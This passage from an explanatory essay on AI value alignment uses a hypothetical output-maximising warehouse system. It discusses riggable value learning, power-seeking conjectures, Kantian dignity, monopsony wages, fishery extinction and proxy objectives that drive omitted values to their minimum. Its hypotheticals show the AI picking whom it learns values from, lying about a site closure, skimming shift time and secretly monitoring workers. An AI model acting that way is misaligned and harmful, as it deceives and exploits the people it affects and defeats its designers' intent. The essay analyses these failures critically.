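A child following Dewey's rule will visit the mother even if the visit lowers the score by 1 point whichever goal the child ends up with. A future banker would score 9 after visiting her and 10 after asking the father, and a future doctor would score 0 and 1. The child still makes the visit because it produces a banker who scores 9, while asking the father produces a doctor who scores 1. The rule scores each future by the goals the agent would have in that future, which gives the agent a reason to bring about a future in which its goals are easy to meet.

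Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, what it expects to learn. This safeguard is useful but incomplete. For example, a chess program might toss a coin to decide whether it plays white or black, with the goal of making its own side win. Before the toss, it can press a button that switches its goal to making the other side win. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it favours, so the process counts as unriggable. The program still presses the button, because it can then meet its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. A stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires the goal to depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. One way to meet this condition is to base the goal on what the parents would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed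 way.

A warehouse system could ask either the site managers or the packers how much injuries matter. If it can predict that the managers will give injuries less weight, and output is easier to raise than injuries are to prevent, it has a reason to ask the managers. It might also ask the packers the day after a bonus, when they may be less inclined to complain. The company can forbid both, but it would then be patching the rule for learning what people value, much as it once patched the objective.

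### People who disagree, and a system that stays unsure

The formal games include one human, but the warehouse chain involves directors, packers, customers and neighbours. If the human in the game is a director who wants output, a perfect value learner will learn to pursue output on the director's behalf. Soares warns that a superintelligent system controlled by a few operators would be a moral hazard on an extraordinary scale.

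Counting everyone raises another problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on proofs in ethics that no complete ranking of outcomes can respect all of people's strong convictions about welfare. Ranking by total wellbeing, for instance, puts a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one that is very happy. Ranking by average wellbeing avoids this, but can rank adding a few tortured people above adding many contented ones. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from human supervisors doesn't help, because their choices will contain the same contradictions.

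He proposes leaving the system unsure which ranking is right. Suppose people are convinced that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of these three convictions. If the system spreads its confidence over several rankings, the probabilities of violating each conviction must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. For a cycle of n convictions, at least one is 1/n or more. A system that acknowledged this uncertainty could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision. More data wouldn't remove this uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about whether packers like ten-hour days, so it might keep the system deferring for longer.

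Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents will try to disempower others in almost all cases if their objectives are certain and open-ended, with more always being better. Net output is such an objective. He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports this link between certainty and disempowering others with a comparison to politics, where totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty.

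He proves neither, and both look too strong. Tarsney's point that rivals make it risky to grab power counts against the first. The second is doubtful because money and control help with nearly any goal, so an agent that doesn't yet know its goal could have good reason to collect them while it finds out. The off-switch game suggests that, to be restrained, the agent must believe that people's choices are evidence about its goal and that it can't learn as much by bypassing them. The exception in the second conjecture is also wide enough that a system could invoke it by describing a long strike as a threat to most objectives.

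### Doing without a final goal

Wentworth and Lorell, who contrasted the lone baker with the restaurant chef, hope to avoid having to choose the right final goal. They argue that instrumental goals are friendlier than final ones because each comes with an unstated constraint not to wreck the others. The chef, for example, looks after the oven and the other cooks, and also anything else a future dish might need, because nobody knows what customers will order.

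Wentworth and Lorell turn the usual worry about instrumental convergence around. Almost every job in a kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake would take them all, but a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed leaves them free for whoever needs them, and wipes down a counter when that is easy. If people everywhere need much the same basic things, whatever their ultimate goals, then an agent that took care not to spoil those things would stay out of nearly everyone's way, even without knowing their goals. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent may not need a terminal goal, and that its goals could be instrumental "all the way up". They suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks to see whether these habits appear.

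The post drew sharp replies. One reader pointed out that the cooks are considerate because they all work for the same restaurant, and that any two agents who knew they shared a goal would coordinate, whether or not the goal was instrumental. The reader also predicted that an agent devoted to generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Someone defending the post replied that the agent could build those things only where this didn't interfere with others' plans, and would leave them available for others to use. The discussion then moved to property rights. A single planner might run an internal market, with a price on every resource and every kind of pollution, and considerate behaviour would mean respecting the rights that almost any set of goals would call for.

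That approach is promising for running the warehouse well, but it is doubtful that it would make the warehouse humane. A head chef may close a restaurant for months to renovate it, which helps the restaurant but leaves the cooks without wages. Commenters also observed that the duty not to wreck other goals fails in policing and war, where the aim is to wreck someone else's plan. A company in a bitter strike might see its position the same way.

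The objection most relevant to the packers came from a reader whose friend had played loud dance music in the woods at midnight on a camping trip. The others in the group saw no harm in it because there was nobody within hundreds of metres, but the reader was thinking of the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Whether the music disturbed anyone depended on who counted as someone. Another reader said that a chef's rules do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, but thought the idea might still let designers specify a system's goals much less precisely. Designers would still have to specify that the packers count.

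## What is lost when dignity and stability are valued only as means

Suppose robots stay expensive, the safety programme keeps paying for itself, and the original warehouse system, which still pursues only net output, treats the packers well until they retire. Some philosophers would say that the packers have still lost something, because the system would have treated them badly if that had raised net output. Others would say that the packers have nothing to complain about, since they kept their backs healthy and their wages steady.

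### Price and dignity

The complaint goes back to Immanuel Kant, who distinguishes between what has a price and what has a dignity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, so a company loses nothing when it swaps one forklift for another just as good. Nothing can replace what has dignity, because it "admits of no equivalent".

Kant thought that skill and hard work have a market price, which means that something equivalent can replace them. So a company does not violate dignity just by replacing a packer's lifting with a robot's. The packer has dignity as someone who can act on moral principles. Kant argued that other things have worth only because somebody wants or needs them, whereas a person's worth does not depend on being wanted.

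Kant concluded that we must treat people "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of waiters who use customers to get tips and customers who use waiters to get food. Similarly, a company may employ packers to ship its goods.

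Kant's example of breaking the rule is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender can't agree to this plan without knowing about it. The warehouse system might do something similar when it plans to close a site in six months. Packers who knew would start leaving, and paying them bonuses to stay would cost $200,000. Telling them that the site is safe would cost nothing, so the system would lie unless it expected the lie to cost it at least $200,000 in lost trust elsewhere.

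Its designers could try to prevent this by adding respect for honesty to its objective. Say the system subtracts an amount k for each person it deceives. If it can gain G by lying to n people, it lies whenever:

G > k × n

With k at $5,000 per packer and 200 packers, the AI gives up any gain below $1 million to be honest, so it tells them about the closure. It would still lie for a gain of $1.5 million. A Kantian would say that the designers have put a price on the packers' dignity, whatever they call k, and that increasing k only raises that price.

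Making k infinite doesn't help. Almost any announcement has some small chance of misleading somebody, so almost every plan would score minus infinity, and the system could not choose between them. Bader's *The dignity of humanity* avoids the problem by arguing that being human is a status rather than an amount of value. A status limits what others may do to a person and doesn't have to be added up. A system that minimised the total number of lies would lie to one packer to stop a manager from lying to five. Kantians would forbid that for the same reason they forbid a surgeon to take an unwilling donor's organs to save five patients.

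In the warehouse, this would make dignity a hard constraint, which the system could satisfy by doing the minimum, as it did with the safety rule. If it were told never to lie, it would look for true statements that kept the packers from guessing that the site was about to close.

Kant's rule has no exceptions, which is hard to accept. The encyclopedia describes a case in which someone saves a million people from nuclear war by using one person who has no chance to refuse. Some philosophers think this is permissible. If they are right, enough lives can outweigh the rule, but it doesn't follow that $200,000 of output can. Kant also left open how the rule applies to some kinds of risk. Every employer accepts some risk of injury. One that doesn't buy every possible hoist hasn't necessarily put a price on its staff, but hiding the risk from them would be much harder to defend.

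### Employing people and just using them

How much the lucky packers have to complain about depends on what counts as using someone *merely* as a means. The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people are used this way when they have no chance to prevent the use by refusing it. Deception and force both take that chance away. By this test, the system wrongs the packers when it lies about the closure, but not when it hires them on terms they understand and could turn down, so packers to whom it never lies have no complaint.

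Pauline Kleingeld (2020) proposes a stricter test, based on the agent's own reasoning. An agent uses people merely as means unless it makes the use conditional on their genuine consent as a matter of moral principle. The warehouse system never does this. It asks for consent when the law requires it or when unwilling packers would work slowly, and it would stop asking if asking lowered net output. By Kleingeld's test, it uses every packer merely as a means, including those who love the job. Critics reply that the test is too broad. Someone who moves so that a stranger's head blocks the sun has used the stranger without asking, but hardly seems to have done wrong.

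Parfit objected to judging acts by the attitude behind them. In his example, a gangster regards a barista as a mere tool and would do anything to her that served his interests, but he pays for his coffee. His attitude is appalling, but it's hard to see what he has done wrong. The warehouse system may similarly treat packers well while regarding them as mere tools. On this view, people care about how others treat them, and a hoist protects a packer's back equally well whether it was installed out of concern or because of a forecast.

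### The sensible knave

The barista might still want to know what the gangster will do on a day when robbing her would suit him better. Hume describes a more respectable version of the gangster in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). This *sensible knave* agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that society couldn't survive without rules of property. But he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", acting dishonestly when it would bring him a large gain and do society no considerable damage.

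The warehouse system could do this with the time clock. If it rounds each shift down by two minutes, a packer who works 250 shifts a year at $20 an hour loses about $167, which few people would notice. Across 200 packers, the company gains about $33,000 a year.

Hume admitted that it would be difficult to convince a man who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer. His own reply relies largely on feeling. Most people recoil from treachery, and honest people enjoy peace of mind. He added that knaves who plan to cheat moderately and in secret tend to give in to temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. Even the successful ones, he wrote, give up their good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

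Little of this applies to the warehouse system. Its only objective is extra output, so it can't regret giving up peace of mind to get it. It could misjudge which lies are safe, but better forecasts would make that mistake less common. Hume also thought that a man free to design his own character would choose benevolence, because kindness is pleasant and wins goodwill. A system that could rewrite its goals would have only the goodwill as a reason. This leads back to Gauthier's bargain, which depends on the packers having something to offer.

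The knave is a problem for anyone who says that only conduct matters. He behaves like an honest man except when he can cheat safely, and then his motive determines what he does. So even packers who care only about how the system treats them have a reason to care about its motives. They could ignore those motives only if the exceptions were so rare or harmless that valuing people as means led to nearly the same conduct as valuing them for themselves.

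### Norton's convergence hypothesis

Environmental philosophers have argued over a similar claim about nature since the early 1990s. Their field grew out of the suspicion that Western ethics protects nature only for people's sake. Minteer's *Unity among Environmentalists* describes a thought experiment, published by Richard Routley in 1973, in which the last man alive sets about destroying every animal and plant on Earth. If only human interests count, he does nothing wrong. Many philosophers concluded that nature must have value of its own, and that sound policy must be based on that value.

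Bryan Norton doubted that policy depends on whether people value nature for its own sake. In *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), he defines the *convergence hypothesis* as the claim that anyone who considers the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a consistent and reasonable person who values nature for its own sake could also accept. His reason is that both sides need ecosystems to stay healthy for generations. Wetlands, for example, absorb nutrients, limit algae and support migrating birds, so hunters and birdwatchers campaign to protect the same marshes. American law also protects them, and Minteer observes that it does so for flood control, water supply, recreation and other human purposes.

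Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, explains why he prefers to judge actions rather than motives. In the 1980s some Deep Ecologists, who valued nature for itself, cared so much about pure motives that they classed Gifford Pinchot with the robber barons, even though he had saved 172 million acres of national forest for the public.

This is the best case for the view that motives don't matter much, but its critics have found issues on which different motives lead to different policies. Stenmark (2002), in *The Relevance of Environmental Ethical Theories for Policy Making*, names population growth, wilderness preservation and wildlife management. Norton himself had pointed out that alliances can be temporary. Someone who holds a wilderness sacred and someone who enjoys hiking there will both oppose a strip mine. Once they have stopped it, the hiker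 may want a bigger car park, which the other person thinks would degrade the place.

Rolston's example of ducks in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics* (2009) bears most closely on the packers. Ducks need grit to digest their food, so they swallow spent lead shot from the bottom of ponds and die slowly of lead poisoning. This killed two to three million ducks and geese a year, but the duck population hardly changed because ducks breed quickly. Steel shot cost only a little more, yet hunters and weapons manufacturers resisted it for decades. A hunter who wants plenty of ducks can replace a dead one with another, so for the hunter each duck has an equivalent, in Kant's sense. A warehouse with many applicants can treat its packers as replaceable in the same way.

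Rolston also suspects that Norton can explain away any counterexample by widening what counts as a human interest. Norton wants Norwegian sheep farmers to accept wolves, partly so that future generations don't lose the experience of wilderness. Rolston thinks that if human interests can be that broad, the policies agree only because Norton has changed the definition. Norton concedes that the interests of people and other species only "usually converge".

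Another dispute matters more for a well-informed AI. Brian Steverson argued in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995) that Norton had not established convergence, citing a possible world in which people have nearly complete biological knowledge. Norton replied that his hypothesis is about real policies, so an imaginary world can't refute it. That is a fair defence of a claim about forests today. But one reason to protect every species is that nobody knows which ones people will need, and better knowledge would weaken that reason. Similarly, a system with excellent data on its staff would know which of them it could do without.

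The few empirical tests give the hypothesis qualified support. Manning, Valliere and Minteer (1999), in *Values, Ethics, and Attitudes Toward National Forest Management*, surveyed Vermont residents about a nearby national forest. People held a mixture of human-centred and nature-centred ethics, and on the whole they supported managing the forest as an ecosystem. Minteer and Manning, in *Convergence in environmental values*, concluded from their study of the Vermont public that a generalised version of Norton's thesis holds. But values and ethics also explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to managing the forest. If everyone's values led to the same policies, they would explain very little. (The figure covers people's environmental values in general, so it doesn't isolate the belief that nature matters for itself.)

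The reasons given for a policy may also affect how much support it gets. *Conservation for nature and wildlife's sake* (Yehle) describes an experiment with 1,604 Americans on two policies, larger conservation areas and infrastructure for wildlife. Some participants read that nature is useful to people, some read that it is valuable in itself, and a control group read neither. The results partly supported the idea that appealing to nature's own value makes a policy more acceptable.

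Even if Norton is right about forests, his hypothesis offers the packers little reassurance. It applies to people who consider every human value, including beauty, affection and the interests of future generations, while the warehouse system considers only one. The hypothesis could lend some support to a value learner that served a broad range of human ends, but the warehouse system is closer to the purely economic outlook that Norton rejects.

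Katie McShane (2008), replying to Norton, doubts that agreement on policy would settle the matter. She points out that ordinary people see an important difference between loving someone and "just using her". If a man said that he respected a woman, but that her value lay entirely in how well she served men's interests, we would doubt that he respected her. The lucky packers could likewise doubt that the system respects them. This seems a real loss, though a smaller one than a ruined back, and people who get respect from colleagues and family might bear it easily. They have more to fear from cases where treating them well is not efficient.

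### Order by consent, dependence or surveillance

Unlike dignity, stability can be valued as a means without insulting anyone, because most people want a stable society largely for what it makes possible, such as saving for a house or bringing up children. A system also has a strong reason to value stability, since planning depends on forecasts and unrest makes them less reliable.

But the system needs only its own plans to be predictable, and it can achieve that by making other people's lives less predictable. If it cancels shifts at two hours' notice whenever orders fall, its staffing matches demand almost perfectly, but the packers can't arrange childcare. It can also keep order without being fair. Its data will show the same low absence whether packers turn up because they helped to set the rota and think it reasonable, because they can't afford to leave, or because the system is watching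 them.

Say that unplanned absences and walkouts cost the chain $900,000 a year, and the system is considering three remedies:

- **Fair scheduling:** the packers help to write the rota rules, get their shifts three weeks ahead and can swap them.
- **Staff loans:** the company lends packers money for cars and rent deposits, and anyone who leaves must repay it at once.
- **Closer monitoring:** the system tracks packers' movements and scans their work messages to predict who will be absent or is planning a walkout. The equipment costs $250,000 a year, and lost goodwill costs another $100,000.

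| Remedy | Yearly cost | Disruption prevented | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fair scheduling | $400,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Staff loans | $200,000 | $480,000 | $280,000 |
| Closer monitoring | $350,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 |

The system chooses fair scheduling over the loans by a margin of only $20,000. If the packers' meetings about the rota took up slightly more paid time than expected, it would choose the loans instead, so its choice doesn't show that it values the packers' consent.

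The packers would sign the loan agreements voluntarily and know what they were signing, but they might still be just being used. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a rich man offers to pay for good schools for a poor woman's children if she will be his personal slave. She understands the offer, and he doesn't threaten her, but many people would still say he is just using her. The staff loans are far milder, but they too keep people in place by making it hard to leave.

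Secretly monitoring people isn't always wrong. Suppose some lost hikers, too embarrassed to ask for help, secretly follow an experienced one down a mountain. They use his knowledge without giving him a choice, yet this seems harmless. One proposed explanation is that he has no right to decide whether they follow him. Packers have a much stronger claim to decide whether their employer may read their messages. They can't refuse if the system reads them secretly, and if it tells them, they can refuse only by quitting, which is hard for someone with a loan to repay.

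A workforce can also remain stable while it is being cheated. Hume's knave looks for frauds that won't seriously disrupt society, and the two minutes missing from each shift wouldn't provoke a walkout. The system therefore has reason to keep its thefts small enough to avoid unrest, but not to stop them.

Fair scheduling also depends on monitoring staying expensive. If the equipment falls in price from $250,000 to $150,000 a year, closer monitoring yields a net gain of $350,000 and becomes the best choice, even before counting any savings from the lower wages it makes possible. The system then drops the rota rules, although they work as well as before. Restoring them alongside the monitoring would lose money, because they cost $400,000 and only $300,000 of disruption would remain to prevent.

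## How far human welfare and efficiency go together

Fair scheduling was the warehouse system's best choice only because of the invented figures. Gap, the American clothing chain, tried something similar in real shops, and the results are among the best evidence that treating people well can raise output.

### Steadier shifts at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised experiment in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. All of Gap's American stores had just begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had given up on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started. In 19 of the 28 stores, chosen at random, managers also tried to give people the same shifts from week to week, staff could swap shifts through an app, and a core group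 got a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Some of these stores also received extra staff when the additional staffing was likely to raise sales. The other nine stores were the comparison group.

The programme raised median sales by 7%, in an industry where companies often work hard for 1% or 2%. Sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. Williams and colleagues estimate that the nineteen stores took in an extra $2.9 million over 35 weeks, while the extra staff cost about $31,200. The extra revenue was far larger than the extra cost, but it wasn't all profit, since Gap had to buy the clothes it sold, and the cost figure leaves out managers' time.

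The warehouse system might have missed this gain, because it measured the value of its safety programme by counting resignations. Overall staff turnover at Gap didn't change, but experienced staff stayed longer, and they presumably sell more and know where things are. Managers also thought that people arrived on time more often, since they could catch the same bus every day.

Gap's own scheduling software had a similar limitation. It forecast each store's sales from the previous year's figures, converted the forecast into hours of labour and divided those hours among the staff. It did not account for late arrivals, untidy shelves or the time managers spent repairing its schedules. Head office still trusted the software and discouraged managers from changing its schedules. Yet changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the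 rest on head office, which moved promotions, deliveries and executives' visits at short notice. One manager used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for an executive's visit that never happened.

This evidence supports the optimist's expectation that a better-informed system will treat people better, but the staff's own gains were mixed. In the spring of 2016, when the programme was at its fullest, staff in the nineteen stores worked an average of 18.3 hours a week, against 19.9 in the other stores. At the same hourly wage, that is 8% less pay, and about half of the part-time staff wanted more hours. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a later paper on the experiment, uses an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares stores by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how closely their managers followed the programme. In one version of that analysis, productivity rose by 5.1% because sales rose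 by 3.2% and labour fell by 1.8%. The rise in sales was less than half the headline figure, and about a third of the productivity gain came from using less labour.

The evidence also comes from only 28 stores of one company, Gap, which helped to fund the research. That is a narrow base for a general rule. Even Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out, and it had already cut the two weeks' notice to ten days, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. A competent optimiser would be less likely than Gap to pass up the money.

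### Happier workers and higher share prices

Gap changed several things at once, so its experiment can't show whether staff sold more because they felt better. *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2020) measured happiness directly. Every week for six months, the researchers emailed about 1,800 sales workers in 11 British Telecom call centres, asking them to click one of five faces to show how happy they had felt.

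Good sales can make staff happy, so the researchers could not estimate how much mood altered sales just by comparing happy weeks with unhappy ones. Instead, they compared call centres that had different weather in the same week. Bad weather near a centre made its staff less happy, but it had little to do with who was ringing, because the calls came from all over the country.

Their 2020 draft found that a rise in happiness of one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week change for a worker, increased sales by 18–24%, or four to six sales a week. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), a summary of the published version, puts the effect at about 12% for each one-point rise in happiness, and closer to 20% for complicated sales that involved negotiation. Happier workers handled more calls an hour and turned more of them into sales, but they didn't attend more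 or take shorter breaks.

The study shows that mood affects sales, but De Neve's comment that "both the moral and business cases are now settled" goes too far. The changes in mood came from the weather, which the company doesn't have to pay for or manage. To decide whether longer breaks would pay, the company would also need to know how much they improve mood and what they cost. A system that relied on the study might buy brighter lights before it considered longer breaks.

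A better mood doesn't help with every kind of work. Bellet and colleagues acknowledge contrary results from American call-centre workers, most of whom weren't selling anything. Better moods were linked to slower work, though this link was weaker for people whose pay depended on their results. Speed is a poorer measure of performance than sales, because a longer call may be a better one, but a warehouse system that counts boxes an hour is measuring speed.

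The usual evidence about whole companies over decades comes from Edmans's *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, which tracked the shares of the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" from 1984 to 2009. They returned 3.5% a year more than a standard model predicts from four common influences on share prices, and 2.1% a year more than other companies in the same industries. Over 25 years, an extra 3.5% a year makes an investment worth about 2.4 times what it would otherwise be.

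Using later share returns helps answer the objection that profitable companies can afford to treat staff well. Investors already know which companies are profitable, so the share price should reflect current profits from the start. The excess return suggests that investors underestimated what satisfied staff would bring in later, though it could also reflect good management in general. Excess returns reflect surprise, so this one would disappear if investors came to understand the value of satisfied staff, even if that value stayed the same. A later null result would therefore not refute Edmans.

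### Thirty minutes of rest, or sixty

These studies all measure the effect of treating people somewhat better than they are treated now. To see why that matters, imagine that a packer's output per shift depends on rest as follows:

| Rest in the shift | Units packed |
|---:|---:|
| 0 minutes | 900 |
| 30 minutes | 960 |
| 60 minutes | 940 |
| 90 minutes | 880 |

If the warehouse gives no breaks, trying 30 minutes of rest will raise output by almost 7%. The optimist can fairly cite that result, and the system will adopt the break. But it will stop at 30 minutes, even if the packers need 60 to get home without pain, because the second half hour would reduce output by 20 units a shift.

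A researcher who arrived after the system had set the breaks would find that more rest lowers output by 2%. Both experiments would be sound, because they would start from different amounts of rest. The results from Gap suggest that some employers treat people worse than would be most profitable, and a competent optimiser would correct that. After that, no changes that improve both welfare and profit would remain. The field studies are therefore good evidence that the system would treat the packers better than a careless manager does, but much weaker evidence that it would treat them as well as they need.

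The system gives no weight to the packers' comfort, so it stops adding rest when more would no longer raise output. At that point, another minute would barely change output but would still benefit the packers. If the packers chose, they would keep adding minutes until the next one was worth less to them than the output lost. The full hour would reduce the company's output by only 2%, so anyone who gave the packers' comfort even a little weight would grant it.

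Trading pay for better conditions can bring welfare and efficiency closer together. Say that each unit is worth 50 cents, so the longer break costs the company $10 a shift, and that a packer would give up $15 of pay to have it. If the packer takes the break and a $12 pay cut, both sides gain, though the packer is paying to protect their own health. A system that maximises net output would offer that deal if it could. It can't if pay is already at the legal minimum, and it has no reason to if the damage to packers' backs appears ten years later and the packers, not knowing this, would give up only $5.

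### Paying less than the work brings in

The packers' interests conflict more directly with the system's goal over wages, because each dollar cut from the wage bill adds a dollar to net output. Competition limits how far the system can cut wages. If nothing stopped workers from changing jobs, a warehouse that paid slightly less than its neighbours would soon lose all its staff. But workers may have children at the local school, lack a car, or not know what other employers pay, so an employer who pays slightly less loses only some of them. Economists call this power to set wages *monopsony*.

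The usual measure of it is the elasticity of labour supply to the employer, ε. If ε is 4, raising pay by 1% eventually brings in 4% more workers, and cutting it by 1% loses 4%. Let p be the value that each packer adds in an hour and w the hourly wage. A 1% rise costs the company 1% of w for every packer it already has. It also attracts ε% more packers, each of whom brings in p − w. At the most profitable wage the two effects balance:

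ε(p − w) = w

which gives:

w = p × ε/(1 + ε)

If a packer adds $30 an hour and ε is 9, the system pays $27. If ε is 4, it pays $24, and if ε is 2, it pays $20. The packers work equally well in all three cases, and the only difference is how easily they could go elsewhere. (The formula leaves out the benefits of higher wages for effort and loyalty, which would push pay up again.)

Whether this counts as efficiency depends on whose costs are counted. Moving $6 an hour from a packer to the company ships no extra boxes, so society as a whole saves nothing. It may even lose, because a person who would work for $26 an hour and add $30 of value stays at home if the warehouse pays $24. But the company's objective subtracts wages just as it subtracts electricity costs, so the system can't distinguish paying less from wasting less. An objective of boxes per hour of work would not have this fault,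 though it would have others.

A well-informed system could take this further than a human manager who sets one rate for everybody. It might work out from shift requests, home addresses and past job applications that one packer has an ε of 9 and another, who has to collect a child at four o'clock, has an ε of 2. It would then pay the first $27 and the second $20 for packing the same boxes, so knowing more about the second packer's life would make that packer worse off.

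Employers have power over hours as well as pay. Williams and colleagues cite a national survey of retail workers aged 26 to 32 in which 44% said their employer alone decided when they worked, and half knew their schedule a week or less in advance.

### When it pays to catch the last fish

The optimist's woodland was safe as long as its owner was patient enough. Economists once hoped that private ownership would protect fish in the same way. When anyone can fish, nobody gains by leaving fish in the sea, because somebody else will catch them. A single owner would keep whatever the fish produced later. James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner argued in 1962 that such an owner would therefore never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

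The mathematician Colin Clark disagreed. His paper *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) showed that an owner who wants to make the most money may do best to kill every animal. For example, a stock of fish worth $100 million that grows by at most 5% a year can yield at most $5 million a year indefinitely. If the owner catches and sells all the fish and invests the money at 10%, it yields $10 million a year.

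Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the mathematics. Let x be the size of the stock, G its size if nobody fished, and r its fastest rate of growth, which it approaches when fish are few and food is plentiful. Each year the stock grows by:

F(x) = r × x × (1 − x/G)

Let δ be the owner's discount rate, the yearly return that the owner could get elsewhere. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many are left, the owner reduces the stock until one more tonne of fish in the sea would yield the same return as money in the bank:

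r(1 − 2x/G) = δ

Solving for x gives the stock that the owner keeps:

x = (G/2) × (1 − δ/r)

An owner with a discount rate of zero keeps half the natural stock, which produces the largest sustainable catch. If the stock's growth rate r is 5% and the discount rate δ is 3%, the owner keeps a fifth of the natural stock. Once δ reaches 5%, the formula gives a stock of zero.

Extinction also requires that the last fish be worth catching. If the price of a fish is less than the cost of finding one of the last few, the owner stops and some survive. This protects species that spread out as they become rare much more than it protects those that swim in dense shoals, which boats can catch cheaply even when few are left.

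When costs do rise as the stock shrinks, leaving a fish in the sea pays in two ways, since it breeds and also makes other fish cheaper to find. Under Clark's stricter condition, which allows for this, extinction is the best plan if δ is more than twice r and the last fish are still profitable to catch. The owner who compared 10% with 5% is exactly on that line, so the simple comparison of $5 million with $10 million doesn't quite settle the matter, though it would if δ were 11%.

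Researchers still disagree about how often real fisheries meet these conditions. In 2007 Quentin Grafton and colleagues published evidence that the most profitable stocks are larger than those that give the biggest catch, even at high discount rates, and that the danger of extinction is not real. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that fears of extinction under private ownership are "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment on that article, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody can presume extinction, even when the species grows very slowly and the owner has a much higher discount rate.

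Part of the argument is about how the catch responds to effort and to the size of the stock. Both sides used the formula:

h = q × E^α × x^β

Here h is the catch, E is fishing effort and q is a constant. Clark showed that if α + β is more than 1, extermination is never profitable, whatever the discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it profitable. According to Munro and Sumaila, his critics' own estimates of α and β for one fishery added up to exactly 1. Munro and Sumaila were Clark's co-authors in the dispute, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the mathematics behind the condition.

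A low discount rate doesn't always prevent extinction either. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) considers species that die out below some minimum population. If earlier overfishing has left the stock just above that minimum, it will recover so slowly that even a patient owner can profit more by fishing it to extinction. This happens only if catching some animals below the minimum is still profitable. In the same model, a large initial stock can survive a high discount rate when each extra fish in a season's catch brings a smaller benefit.

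The owner in these models makes no mistakes about the stock, so better information would not save the fish. As with the woodland, the outcome depends on the return the company expects on its money. Many people value the existence of a species they will never see or eat. Munro and Sumaila explain that adding this value to the calculation can stop the extermination, but a private owner has little reason to add it, because nobody pays the owner for it.

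### What happens to whatever the objective omits

In each of these cases, people care about something that the objective leaves out or counts only as a cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about proxy objectives of this kind. Marklund and his co-authors, discussed earlier, showed how a proxy can fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result rewards only things that people really want, but fails because it leaves out others.

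They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, such as output, rest and clean air. People's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, which a constraint expresses:

C(s) ≤ 0

C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute k has a lowest possible level, b_k. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

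Their first theorem says that if the robot's efforts settle at some final state s*, then for every omitted attribute k:

s*_k = b_k

Everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the robot has finished maximising its score and some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could reduce that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the robot had not finished.

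This may not be a disaster, since the minimum is tolerable if, say, the law keeps the air fairly clean whatever happens. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push people below it if the lowest possible level of some omitted attribute is bad enough. The theorem also requires that moving the world very far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. That is a natural assumption if each extra unit of a good thing is worth less, or uses up more resources, than the one before.

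Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and about 6.3 for each of the others, a total of 18.6. The best possible outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because those are easier to measure. At first this raises utility, since both were too low, and anyone who judged the system by its first few months would call it a success. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0, which gives a total of 14.1, lower than at the start.

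Designers tend to leave things out of an AI's objective when they are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that advertising revenue is simple to measure, while community wellbeing is extremely hard. In a warehouse, too, it is easier to count boxes than to measure whether people feel respected, so dignity is among the first things a company is likely to omit.

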